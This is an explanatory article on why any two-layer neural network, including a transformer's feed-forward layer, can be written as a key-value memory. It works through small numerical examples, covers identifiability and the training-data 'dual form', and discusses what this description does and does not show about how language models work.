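# Why any two-layer neural network can be described as a key-value memory, and what the description explains

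## What does it mean to call a feed-forward layer a key-value memory?

A feed-forward layer is one of the two main components of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. A key-value memory is a store in which each entry has a key, used to find the entry, and a value, which is what the search returns. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have pointed out that the layer's arithmetic can be interpreted as a search through such a store. This interpretation gives a possible account of where a language model keeps what it learned in training. It can also lead people to conclude that the model retrieves its answers rather than working them out.

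### The layer and its parts

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence it holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The base translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence, then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from other positions, then a feed-forward part processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is usually called the residual stream.

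The dot product of two vectors multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the results. For example, (2, 1)·(1, 1) = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions, so it can serve as a rough measure of how well they match. It is only rough because making one vector longer can increase the dot product without bringing the two directions any closer.

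The first matrix of the feed-forward layer holds a vector of input weights for each hidden neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the incoming vector, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. In the 2017 model the function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second matrix holds a vector of output weights for each neuron. The layer multiplies each of these vectors by its neuron's activation, then adds up the results and a bias vector.

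These layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, so explaining what they do explains most of the model. In the 2017 base model, each had 2048 hidden neurons, four times the width of the vector, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives a factor of four as typical. With a vector of width d, the layer's two matrices then hold 8d² numbers, against 4d² for the attention part. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) use this count to put the feed-forward share at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

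### From exact lookup to soft lookup

An ordinary key-value store returns one value, and only if the query exactly matches a key. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) uses a film database with entries such as the key "Blade Runner directed_by" and the value "Ridley Scott". In a conventional database, a query that misspells the title returns nothing.

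A neural network has trouble learning to use a store like that. Training adjusts each weight slightly, based on how much a small change in that weight would change the error. When the store's output jumps from one entry to another, or from an entry to nothing, there is no gradual change to measure. Earlier memory networks picked the single best-matching entry, so their designers had to mark in the training data which stored sentences supported each answer.

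Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, got rid of the jump. Their system reads a short story (Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom, drops the apple) and then a question (where is the apple?). It turns each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for output, and the question into a third. It takes the dot product of the question vector with every matching vector and passes the scores through a softmax. This function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

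softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The resulting weights are all positive and sum to 1. The system then returns the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every entry therefore contributes in proportion to how well it matches, and the operation is smooth enough to train from questions and answers alone. The system can also search more than once. It adds what it has retrieved to the question vector and uses the sum as the next query, much as a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. Soft retrieval reduced accuracy in the paper's test of 20 question types. With 1,000 training problems per type, the best soft version had an error rate of 12.6%, compared with 6.7% for the older system, which used marked-up sentences.

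Miller and colleagues used the words "key" and "value" in 2016 for a version of the model in which the designer chooses the two halves of an entry separately, the key to resemble questions and the value to resemble answers. The 2015 description of the model had not used these words. For running text, the key might be a window of several words and the value only the word at its centre. With a hand-made database as the source, this version answered 93.9% of their film questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for a memory network without the split. With Wikipedia articles as the source, the figures were 76.2% and 69.9%.

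### The two formulas side by side

Geva and colleagues wrote the feed-forward layer and the soft memory in the same notation. Let x be the incoming vector, K a matrix whose rows are keys and V a matrix whose rows are values. Leaving out the biases,

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

MN(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

where FF is the feed-forward layer, f its nonlinear function and MN the memory network. The expression x·Kᵀ is shorthand for the dot product of x with every key in turn, which gives one score per entry. Multiplying the list of processed scores by V adds up the values, each weighted by its score. Read this way, each hidden neuron is a memory cell. Its input weights are the key and its output weights the value, while its activation, which Geva and colleagues call the memory coefficient, sets how much of the value goes into the output.

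A layer with three cells and vectors of length two is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is (2, 1).

| Cell | Key | Dot product with (2, 1) | Coefficient with ReLU | Coefficient with softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.876 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.118 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0.006 | (5, 5) |

With ReLU, the output is 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 2) + 0·(5, 5) = (3, 2). With softmax, it is roughly (0.91, 0.27). An exact-match store with the same three keys would return nothing, because none equals (2, 1).

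Geva and colleagues correctly describe the softmax as the only difference between the two formulas, but it changes the behaviour quite a lot. Doubling the input to (4, 2) also doubles the ReLU output, to (6, 4), but moves the softmax output to about (0.98, 0.04), because the best match now gets 98% of the weight. Softmax divides a fixed total weight among the cells, while under ReLU each cell's weight depends only on its own score. The contrast is sharper for an input that matches nothing. All three keys have a negative dot product with (1, −2), so the ReLU layer returns (0, 0) and adds nothing to the residual stream. The softmax weights must still add up to 1, so the softmax memory gives about two-fifths each to cells 1 and 3 and returns roughly (2.53, 2.42), a larger vector than it returned for the good match. A softmax memory of this kind can return zero only if some combination of its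 values happens to cancel.

The formulas also leave out where the entries come from. In the memory networks of 2015 and 2016, they come from sentences or database records that people supplied and can read. In a feed-forward layer, the keys and values are weights that start out random and change during training, so they have no labels to show what a given key matches or what its value stands for.

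### Where the idea came from

The comparison is nearly as old as the transformer itself. Attention in the transformer already works with queries, keys and values: the model computes a query at one position, compares it with keys from the positions it may draw on, and returns the softmax-weighted sum of their values. "Key" there means a vector computed afresh from the text at hand. An early version of *Attention Is All You Need*, from June 2017, has an appendix with the heading "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters". In it Vaswani and colleagues set the two formulas next to each other and observe that the feed-forward layer has the same shape as attention, except that its keys and values are trained parameters and ReLU stands in for softmax. (They call the keys the rows of the first matrix. In their formula, with x on the left, they are its columns, and the transposed K above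 avoids the muddle.)

They also tested this by replacing each feed-forward layer in their base translation model with an attention layer that had trainable keys and values, keeping the number of parameters at 2,097,152 per layer. One variant had eight attention heads, which are parallel searches with their own keys and values, and 1,536 key-value pairs per head. Another had 512 pairs per head. The text gives this second variant eight heads and the table gives it sixteen, but only sixteen matches the parameter count. On an English-to-German development set, the base model scored 25.8 BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations (higher is better). The replacements scored 25.5 and 25.9, but took 16 hours to train instead of 12.

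Those differences are small, since changing only the number of ordinary attention heads in the same paper moved the score between 24.9 and 25.8. So a component built as a soft key-value memory can do the job of a feed-forward layer about equally well, at least in a 65-million-parameter translation model. But two components can score the same on a task without working in the same way, and the replacement had softmax, several heads and extra matrices for the queries and outputs, none of which the original layer has.

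*Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) takes the comparison further and removes the separate feed-forward layer. Each attention layer instead has a set of trained key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, alongside the pairs it computes from the text. A single softmax divides the attention weight among all of these pairs. On enwik8, a benchmark in which the model predicts Wikipedia text character by character, the paper's large model scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. A transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers had reached the same score with 209 million. Without persistent vectors, the model did poorly on a similar benchmark.

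They also tested a transformer that kept its feed-forward layers but used softmax instead of ReLU. It did worse than the merged design, and they concluded that the switch "alone is not sufficient". This is a reason not to treat the two formulas as interchangeable in practice, though the comparison is not perfectly clean, since this variant also had fewer layers, each with more entries.

The paper by Geva and colleagues made "key-value memory" the common name for the idea. They credit both the 2015 memory network and the 2019 design. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, also trace the idea back to the 2017 appendix, though in their analysis a "key" is an input from the training data. Geva and colleagues argued that swapping parts in and out reveals little about what the layers do in an ordinary transformer. If the layers are memories, it should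 be possible to find out what they contain, so Geva and colleagues took the new step of examining which training texts activate particular keys in a trained language model.

The wording became stronger between 2017, when the layer "can be seen as a kind of attention", and 2020, when a paper's title stated that feed-forward layers *are* key-value memories. The description may be a finding about transformers or just a notation. If every two-layer network fits the same formula, whatever it computes, then we learn nothing about a particular network from the fit alone. Any discovery has to come from the keys and values that training produced.

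Two-thirds of a language model's parameters can be described as a key-value memory, but the description doesn't show that the model looks things up instead of thinking. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation so far and converses by looking up the right one. The three-cell layer above, by contrast, returned (3, 2) for an input that equals none of its keys, and (3, 2) is not one of its values either.

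## Why does the description fit every two-layer network?

The key-value formula fits every feed-forward layer because it follows from the definition of matrix-vector multiplication. The proof is a few lines of algebra and uses no facts about language, training data or what the layer is good at.

### From two matrices to a sum of cells

Written in full, with the input x as a column of numbers, the layer computes

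y = W₂ f(W₁x + b) + c

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, b holds the biases of the hidden neurons, f is the nonlinear function and c is the output bias. (Geva and colleagues write x to the left of the matrices, so their K is W₁ and their V is W₂ transposed.) Let kᵢ be row i of W₁ and vᵢ be column i of W₂.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives one dot product per row, so the i-th number in W₁x + b is kᵢ·x + bᵢ. The function f acts on each number separately and turns this one into hᵢ = f(kᵢ·x + bᵢ), the activation of neuron i. The second matrix then multiplies the list h of all these activations. The j-th number in the result adds up, over all neurons, hᵢ times the j-th number of vᵢ. Since this holds for every j, each activation simply multiplies its whole column:

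W₂h = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Putting the two steps together gives

y = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ + c

where Σᵢ means "add up over all hidden neurons". This is the key-value description, with kᵢ as the key, f(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) as the memory coefficient and vᵢ as the value.

The description also fits networks with biases. A neuron's bias shifts the threshold for a match. Under ReLU, a cell with a bias of −3 is active only when the dot product exceeds 3. The output bias can be treated as the value of one more cell, with a key of all zeros and a bias of 1, so that its coefficient is 1 for every input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum with the output bias written out, but uses "keys" for the activations rather than the input weights.

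The derivation doesn't depend on training, so the formula holds even for a layer with random weights or one that learned its task badly. In extreme learning machines, for example, engineers can leave the input weights at their random starting values and fit only the output weights. Those input weights are still keys by definition, although nobody has stored anything in them. The formula doesn't depend on the task either. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies it to neurons involved in arithmetic, a task few people would associate with memory.

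### Computing |x| and looking it up

The absolute value |x| is the number x without its minus sign, and

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

because one of the two terms is always zero. As a layer, this has two cells with keys +1 and −1, and both values are 1. For the input 3, the dot products are 3 and −3, the coefficients are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For −2.5, the coefficients are 0 and 2.5, and the output is 2.5. The layer has four weights and gives the right answer for every real number.

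"Memory" is an odd word for this, because a database stores the answer in the value, but here both values are 1, so the answer depends entirely on the coefficients.

A lookup table of |x| for the integers from −100 to 100 has 201 entries, and none for 0.5 or 101. It also fits the formula if the inputs are one-hot, meaning that each integer becomes a list of 201 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the place reserved for that integer. The layer has 201 cells, one for each integer. Each cell's key is its integer's one-hot list, and its value is that integer's absolute value. The list for −7 has its 1 in the 94th place, so its dot product is 1 with the 94th key and 0 with all the others. ReLU leaves these numbers unchanged, so the output is 1·7 = 7.

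This version needs 40,401 input weights and 201 output weights to handle 201 integers, while the two-cell layer handles all numbers with four weights. Its input list also has no place for 0.5. A list of all zeros produces 0, the same output as the integer 0. Encoding 0.5 as a half in each of the places for 0 and 1 would produce the correct output, 0.5. But encoding 0 the same way, as the midpoint of −1 and 1, produces 1 instead of 0.

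The two layers give the same output for all 201 integers, and in both the output is a sum of values weighted by coefficients. So we can't tell from the formula which layer computes its output and which looks it up.

The conversion also works in reverse, from network to table, if the possible inputs are few enough to list. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained language models whose feed-forward layers receive only the starting vector of the current token, with no information from the surrounding text. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each layer has about 128,000 possible inputs. After training, a computer can calculate a layer's output for every token and store the results in a table that replaces the layer. This works whatever the layer does internally. In an ordinary transformer, the vector that reaches the layer also depends on the preceding text, and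 there are far too many possible texts to list.

### A rotation as a key-value memory

The formula doesn't need a nonlinear function either. A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the point (p, q) to (−q, p). With f removed, two cells are enough:

| Cell | Key | Value | Coefficient for the point (3, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) |

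The contributions add up to (−2, 3), which is the point (3, 2) after a quarter-turn. Each key selects one coordinate, and its value gives the direction that coordinate ends up in. The key-value description fits this network even though a rotation is not a memory in the ordinary sense.

Irie and colleagues prove the general statement for linear layers, which only multiply their input by a matrix. If the matrix is a sum of products of value vectors and key vectors, the layer gives the same output as a memory that weights each value by the plain dot product of its key with the input. Any matrix can be written this way, for example with its columns as the values and the coordinate directions as the keys, as in the table. Other choices of keys and values can give the same map.

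A feed-forward layer with ReLU can perform the same rotation using four cells. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), each cell in the table needs a partner with the opposite key and value.

### How many functions the formula covers

The function x² curves, so no finite number of ReLU cells can reproduce it exactly, but they can follow it closely over a limited range. Between 0 and 10, ten cells do fairly well:

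ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

All ten keys are 1, so the cells differ in matching only by their biases. The result is a chain of straight segments that meets the curve at every whole number. At 3.5 it gives 12.5 instead of 12.25, and the error never exceeds 0.25 between 0 and 10. With 100 cells and a bend every 0.1, the largest error in this range falls to 0.0025. Outside the range, the error grows quickly, and at 20 the ten-cell version returns 290 instead of 400.

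Any continuous curve over a limited range allows the same treatment, and the universal approximation theorems extend the result to functions of many inputs. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, sets out the main ones. George Cybenko's theorem, from the late 1980s, concerns sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1. Take any continuous function g whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some finite number of neurons, with suitable weights, gives a sum

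G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

that differs from g(x) by less than ε for every such input. Here σ is the sigmoid, wⱼ is a key and αⱼ is a value that consists of a single number. For a function with several outputs, one can apply the theorem to each output in turn and put all the cells in one layer.

A later theorem by Moshe Leshno and colleagues shows that any continuous function except a polynomial can replace the sigmoid. If f(z) = z², for example, each cell contributes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics has degree at most two. Such a network still fits the key-value formula, but there are many functions it can't approximate. ReLU works because it isn't a polynomial. The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 and stays there, so two ReLU cells make a crude sigmoid. Berzal gives this difference with the opposite sign, so it falls instead of rising, but either version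 works because output weights can be negative.

Every two-layer network is a sum over keys and values, and two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Calling a network a key-value memory therefore rules out none of these functions.

The theorems only establish that a suitable network exists. As Berzal stresses, they don't give the number of neurons needed, and they don't guarantee that training will find the right weights or that a network trained on limited data will do well on new inputs. Andrew Barron did bound the error for one class of functions, those without too much rapid oscillation. With H hidden neurons, a kind of average error over the region is at most C/√H, where C depends on the function. Halving that bound takes four times as many neurons. An actual layer has a fixed width, such as the 2,048 neurons in the 2017 translation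 model, so there are many functions it can't compute.

### Softmax, GELU and gated layers

How well the word "memory" fits depends on the nonlinear function. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) turns a softmax memory into a feed-forward layer by removing a matrix that prepares the query, dropping a scaling factor, and replacing softmax with an arbitrary activation function. Only the last change makes much difference, because the coefficients no longer have to add up to 1.

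In the 2015 memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the output is a weighted average of the stored vectors, so it can't lie outside their range. If softmax replaces ReLU in the two-cell layer for |x|, the output is 1 for every input, because both values are 1. Adding cells doesn't help, because the output still can't exceed the largest value, while |x| grows without limit. A sum with unrestricted coefficients can exceed the largest value.

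GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows coefficients below zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is at most z. For large positive z, the result is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to 0. In between it dips to about −0.17, near z = −0.75. A cell whose key points mildly against the input therefore subtracts a little of its value, and if the mismatch grows, the coefficient climbs back towards zero. Geva and colleagues describe memory coefficients as non-negative. That was true of the ReLU model they studied, but it isn't true of a GELU layer.

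Many current models have moved further from the original design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as open models that use SwiGLU, a gated layer from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each hidden neuron in a gated layer has two vectors of input weights, here called gᵢ and uᵢ, and its coefficient is the product of two scores:

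coefficient = Swish(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The layer's output is still a weighted sum of values, but each value no longer has one obvious key. Jaiswal and colleagues treat uᵢ as the key and the other factor as a learned adjustment that amplifies or suppresses the key's score. This convention is reasonable but not mathematically required.

The coefficient of a gated cell is also a poor measure of how well the input matches. If gᵢ and uᵢ are both 1, the input −1 has the opposite sign to both, yet the coefficient is about 0.27 because it is the product of two negative numbers. But multiplication makes some functions much easier to build. Two SwiGLU cells with values of 1 compute x² exactly for every real number x if both input weights are +1 in one cell and −1 in the other.

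The two-cell layer for |x| makes the versions easy to compare. In each row, the keys are +1 and −1, and both values are 1. In SwiGLU, both input weights of each cell equal its key.

| Version | Can a coefficient be negative? | Must coefficients add up to 1? | Output for 1 | Output for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | No | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | Yes, slightly | No | 0.68 | 2.99 |
| Softmax | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
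| SwiGLU | Yes | No | 1 | 9 |

Shazeer tested the gated layers in a text model. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so he cut the hidden neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters about the same. On held-out text, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. A version that multiplied the two scores without any other nonlinear function reached 1.648. Shazeer offered no explanation for these results and credited "divine benevolence". He didn't use the comparison between feed-forward layers and attention to explain them, although he had co-written the 2017 paper that made it.

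### More than one layer

In a deep network, the formula applies to each feed-forward layer separately. The first layer's keys are compared with a vector that represents the text fairly directly, while a later layer's keys are compared with whatever the earlier layers have produced. A full description of a transformer therefore has to include attention, the residual stream and layer normalisation, which rescales a vector using the average and spread of its own numbers. In the 2017 design of Vaswani and colleagues, layer normalisation follows every addition to the residual stream, so the final vector isn't a plain sum of the values from all the layers.

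Stacking layers can also greatly reduce the number of cells needed. The two-cell layer for |x| can feed a second layer that subtracts 1/2 and takes the absolute value again, using two more cells with biases of −1/2 and +1/2. A third layer does the same with 1/4, and so on, with each layer folding the graph once more. After ten layers and 20 cells, the graph between −1 and 1 is a zigzag of 1,024 straight segments. A single ReLU layer with one input can bend its graph at most once per cell, so it would need at least 1,023 cells to produce the same zigzag. Berzal reports a more general result by Guido Montúfar that the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width.

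The approximation theorems imply that one very wide layer could approximate a whole stack of this kind on a bounded region. The wide layer would also have keys and values, but they needn't resemble those of the stack. Each of the 20 cells in the zigzag contributes to folds that affect many segments at once, while each cell in the single layer can produce only one bend.

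## Does a layer have one correct set of keys and values?

The key-value formula gives each hidden neuron one key and one value, but other sets of keys and values describe the same layer exactly. Some only rescale or rearrange the neurons. Others build the key-value pairs from training examples instead of neurons, which changes both the pairs and how many there are.

### Reordering, rescaling and splitting cells

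The order of the cells makes no difference, because the layer simply adds up their contributions. In a ReLU layer the lengths of the vectors are partly arbitrary too. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z)

so we can multiply a cell's key and bias by c and divide its value by c without changing any output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the name "ReLU scale orbit" to the set of all weight settings related in this way. In the three-cell layer worked through earlier, cell 1 has the key (1, 1) and the value (1, 0). For the input (2, 1) its coefficient is 3 and it contributes (3, 0). With the key (10, 10) and the value (0.1, 0), the coefficient is 30 and the contribution is still (3, 0).

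A large coefficient is therefore not a reliable sign that a cell matters. For that input, cell 1's coefficient is three times cell 2's, but multiplying cell 2's key by 10 and dividing its value by 10 makes cell 2's coefficient larger. Each cell's contribution, which is its coefficient times its value, stays the same, so contributions are safe to compare between cells. One cell's coefficients are also safe to compare across inputs, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

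GELU doesn't allow this exchange, since GELU(2) is 1.95 while 2·GELU(1) is 1.68. SwiGLU allows more freedom than ReLU in one respect. If we treat uᵢ as the key, as Jaiswal and colleagues do, we can multiply it by any nonzero number and divide the value by the same number without changing the output. Multiplying by −1, for example, reverses the direction of both the key and the value.

We can also split a cell in two. Two cells with the same key as cell 1 and the values (5, 5) and (−4, −5) together contribute the same as cell 1, because their values add up to its value, (1, 0). Neither new value resembles the old one. Splitting adds a neuron, so it matters mainly when comparing layers of different widths.

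Some ReLU layers have an exact alternative of the same width whose keys point the opposite way. The crude sigmoid from the previous section is an example:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Each side has two cells, and the 1 on the right is an output bias. At x = 3, the cells on the left have coefficients of 3 and 2, and their difference gives the output 1. On the right, both coefficients are zero, so the output comes entirely from the bias. Someone looking for the inputs that activate each cell would find large numbers on the left and small or negative numbers on the right.

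Without a nonlinear function the freedom is much greater. The quarter-turn in the previous section used the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), with the values (−½, ½) and (½, ½), do the same job. For the point (3, 2) the coefficients are now 5 and 1, and the output is 5·(−½, ½) + 1·(½, ½) = (−2, 3), as before. In general, if K is the matrix of keys, V the matrix with the values as its columns and A any invertible matrix, then

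VK = (VA⁻¹)(AK)

so AK and VA⁻¹ are an equally good set of keys and values. ReLU blocks most of these changes of basis because it acts on each hidden number separately, and a mixture of two hidden numbers behaves differently under it.

### What a network's outputs reveal about its cells

How much freedom remains in a ReLU network is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the function determines the weights. With one input and one output, most of the answer is visible in the function's graph. Each cell bends the graph where its score crosses zero, changing the slope by the value multiplied by the size of the key. We can locate and measure every bend from the function alone, but that doesn't tell us how to divide the product between key and value, or on which side of the bend the cell is active. If several cells bend the graph at the same point, we can see only their combined effect.

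With more inputs, the bends become lines or surfaces whose orientation gives the direction of the key. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned this into a procedure for deep networks. They prove that the regions on which a network is linear can determine its architecture, weights and biases, apart from the order and scale of its neurons. Their algorithm recovered weights from both trained and untrained networks, using only the networks' outputs for chosen inputs. They claim only that such recovery is often possible.

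In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) show that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before includes a network whose only equivalents are its reorderings and rescalings. A transformer's feed-forward layer doesn't meet this condition because it has more hidden neurons than inputs. It does meet the condition in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), which covers networks in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), such architectures have whole regions of weight settings that are identifiable within a suitable class. Settings outside those regions may have further equivalents, like the reversed sigmoid.

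Less is known about networks with several hidden layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as one with a single hidden layer, so the function doesn't always determine the number of layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes the general case beyond one hidden layer as still unknown.

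These results partly support the neuron-by-neuron list. If a ReLU layer of known width has no special coincidences among its weights, its outputs across all inputs determine its keys and values, apart from order and scale. But the results assume that each entry is a neuron and that the observer can try every possible input. Inside a transformer, the layer receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce, and an observer can't detect a bend from the outputs if all those vectors lie on the same side of it.

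### The dual form, with training inputs as keys

Irie and colleagues use a different kind of entry. They take a single linear layer, y = Wx, and ask how its matrix came to have its present numbers. (A feed-forward layer contains two such matrices, so each gets its own description.) Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, and its effect there is proportional to the j-th input. If g lists how fast the error rises with each output, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then one step of training adds

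ΔW = −η·g·xᵀ = e·xᵀ

to the matrix. The vector e = −η·g is the error signal, a small correction to the output. The product e·xᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of e times the j-th number of x. After T steps, with W₀ as the initial weights,

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Applying this matrix to a new input x turns every xₜᵀ into a dot product:

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ

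This is the dual form, in which a "key" is an input from a past training step, not the input weights of a neuron, and a "value" is the error signal from that step. The layer's output is the output of its initial weights plus the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the new input. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer published the corresponding result in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network with a single output. Irie and colleagues, who don't claim the mathematics as new, state it for whole matrices inside deep networks.

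Two training steps are enough to show how this works. Suppose W₀ is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and we train the layer to perform the quarter-turn. The error is half the squared distance between the output and the target, so g is the output minus the target. The learning rate is 0.5.

| Step | Input (key) | Target | Output before the step | Error signal (value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
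| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.75, −0.25) |

After the second step, the rows of W are (−0.25, −0.75) and (0.25, 0.75). For the input (3, 2), the matrix gives (−2.25, 2.25), which is not yet the correct answer, (−2, 3). The dual form starts from W₀x, which is (3, 2). The input's dot products with the two keys are 3 and 5, so the dual form adds 3·(−0.5, 0.5) and 5·(−0.75, −0.25), which gives the same result, (−2.25, 2.25).

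The values are not the same as the layer's training targets. In step 2 the target was (−1, 1), but the stored value is (−0.75, −0.25), which depends on the learning rate and on how step 1 changed the weights.

The dual form also shows what a neuron's key is made of. For row i of a feed-forward layer's first matrix, the formula for W gives

kᵢ = (initial kᵢ) + Σₜ (i-th number of eₜ)·xₜ

so under plain gradient descent a key is its random starting vector plus a mixture of past inputs, each weighted by that neuron's part of the error signal. By the same argument, a neuron's value is its starting vector plus a mixture of error signals, weighted by how active the neuron was at each step. One training example usually changes many cells, and one cell usually carries traces of many examples.

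Irie and colleagues computed these dot products for small networks by recording every input to every linear layer during training. One network had two hidden layers of 800 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. It trained for 3,000 steps of 128 images each, so the dual form of each matrix has 384,000 entries, including a new entry each time an image was repeated. When they added up the dot products for each digit in the last layer, the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer in 84.7% of the cases it got right and 60.1% of those it got wrong. They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text. For a test sentence about an ironclad warship, the best-matching training passages were also about warships and did not include a similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone.

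Those findings concern actual training data, and the neuron-by-neuron list alone could not provide them. But they cover only part of the dual form, because the researchers measured how well the keys matched and left out the values. A training example can match strongly and still push the output away from the answer the network gave.

### Does a layer remember its whole training?

The researchers also remark in the same paper that the dual form keeps every training step in the sum, so nothing is forgotten. They trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The dual form still contains all the digit entries, but the clothing entries interfere with them. Leaving the clothing entries out of the sum would restore the old performance exactly.

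Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) build on this result in *Key-value memory in the brain*. The paper is mainly about human and animal memory. They propose that the medial temporal lobe stores keys and the neocortex stores values, and that recall usually fails because the brain can't find a memory, not because the memory is gone. They also use the dual form to argue that other models are sometimes implicitly key-value memories, since so many contain linear layers trained by gradient descent. They write that such layers effectively store the errors from training and never lose them. However, their diagram of a key-value memory uses the input weights of hidden units as keys and the output weights as values. Both assignments are legitimate, but they treat different things as the memories.

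The claim that nothing is forgotten holds for the sum, but the layer stores only the sum's result, and a different training history can produce the same matrix as in the example above. In this second history, training again starts from the identity matrix with a learning rate of 0.5, but the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the target (−1.5, 0.5). The error signals are (−1.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, −0.25), and the rows of the final matrix are again (−0.25, −0.75) and (0.25, 0.75). The first layer was learning a rotation and the second was learning to give the same answer every time, yet no test of the finished layers could tell them apart. To know which examples occurred, someone has to have recorded them during training. Irie and colleagues accordingly list as a limitation that their analysis doesn't apply to models that are already trained.

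### Domingos on kernel machines

The dual form covers one linear layer at a time. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a similar claim about whole networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with every training example xᵢ:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the kernel K measures similarity, and aᵢ is the weight of example i. Domingos describes this as a method that simply memorises the data, and he disputes the common view that deep networks succeed by discovering new representations.

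His derivation extends the earlier one. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how much the network's output for x would change with a small change in each of its weights. Under gradient descent with extremely small steps, the weights move in the direction −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is how fast the error on example i rises with the output. The output for any other input x therefore changes at the rate

−Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(x)

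The dot product is large when the same weight changes affect the network's output on both inputs. Adding up the changes in output over training gives the final output as the initial output plus one term per training example. Domingos calls the accumulated dot product the path kernel. For a linear model with one output, ∇f(x) is x, and the formula reduces to the 1964 result.

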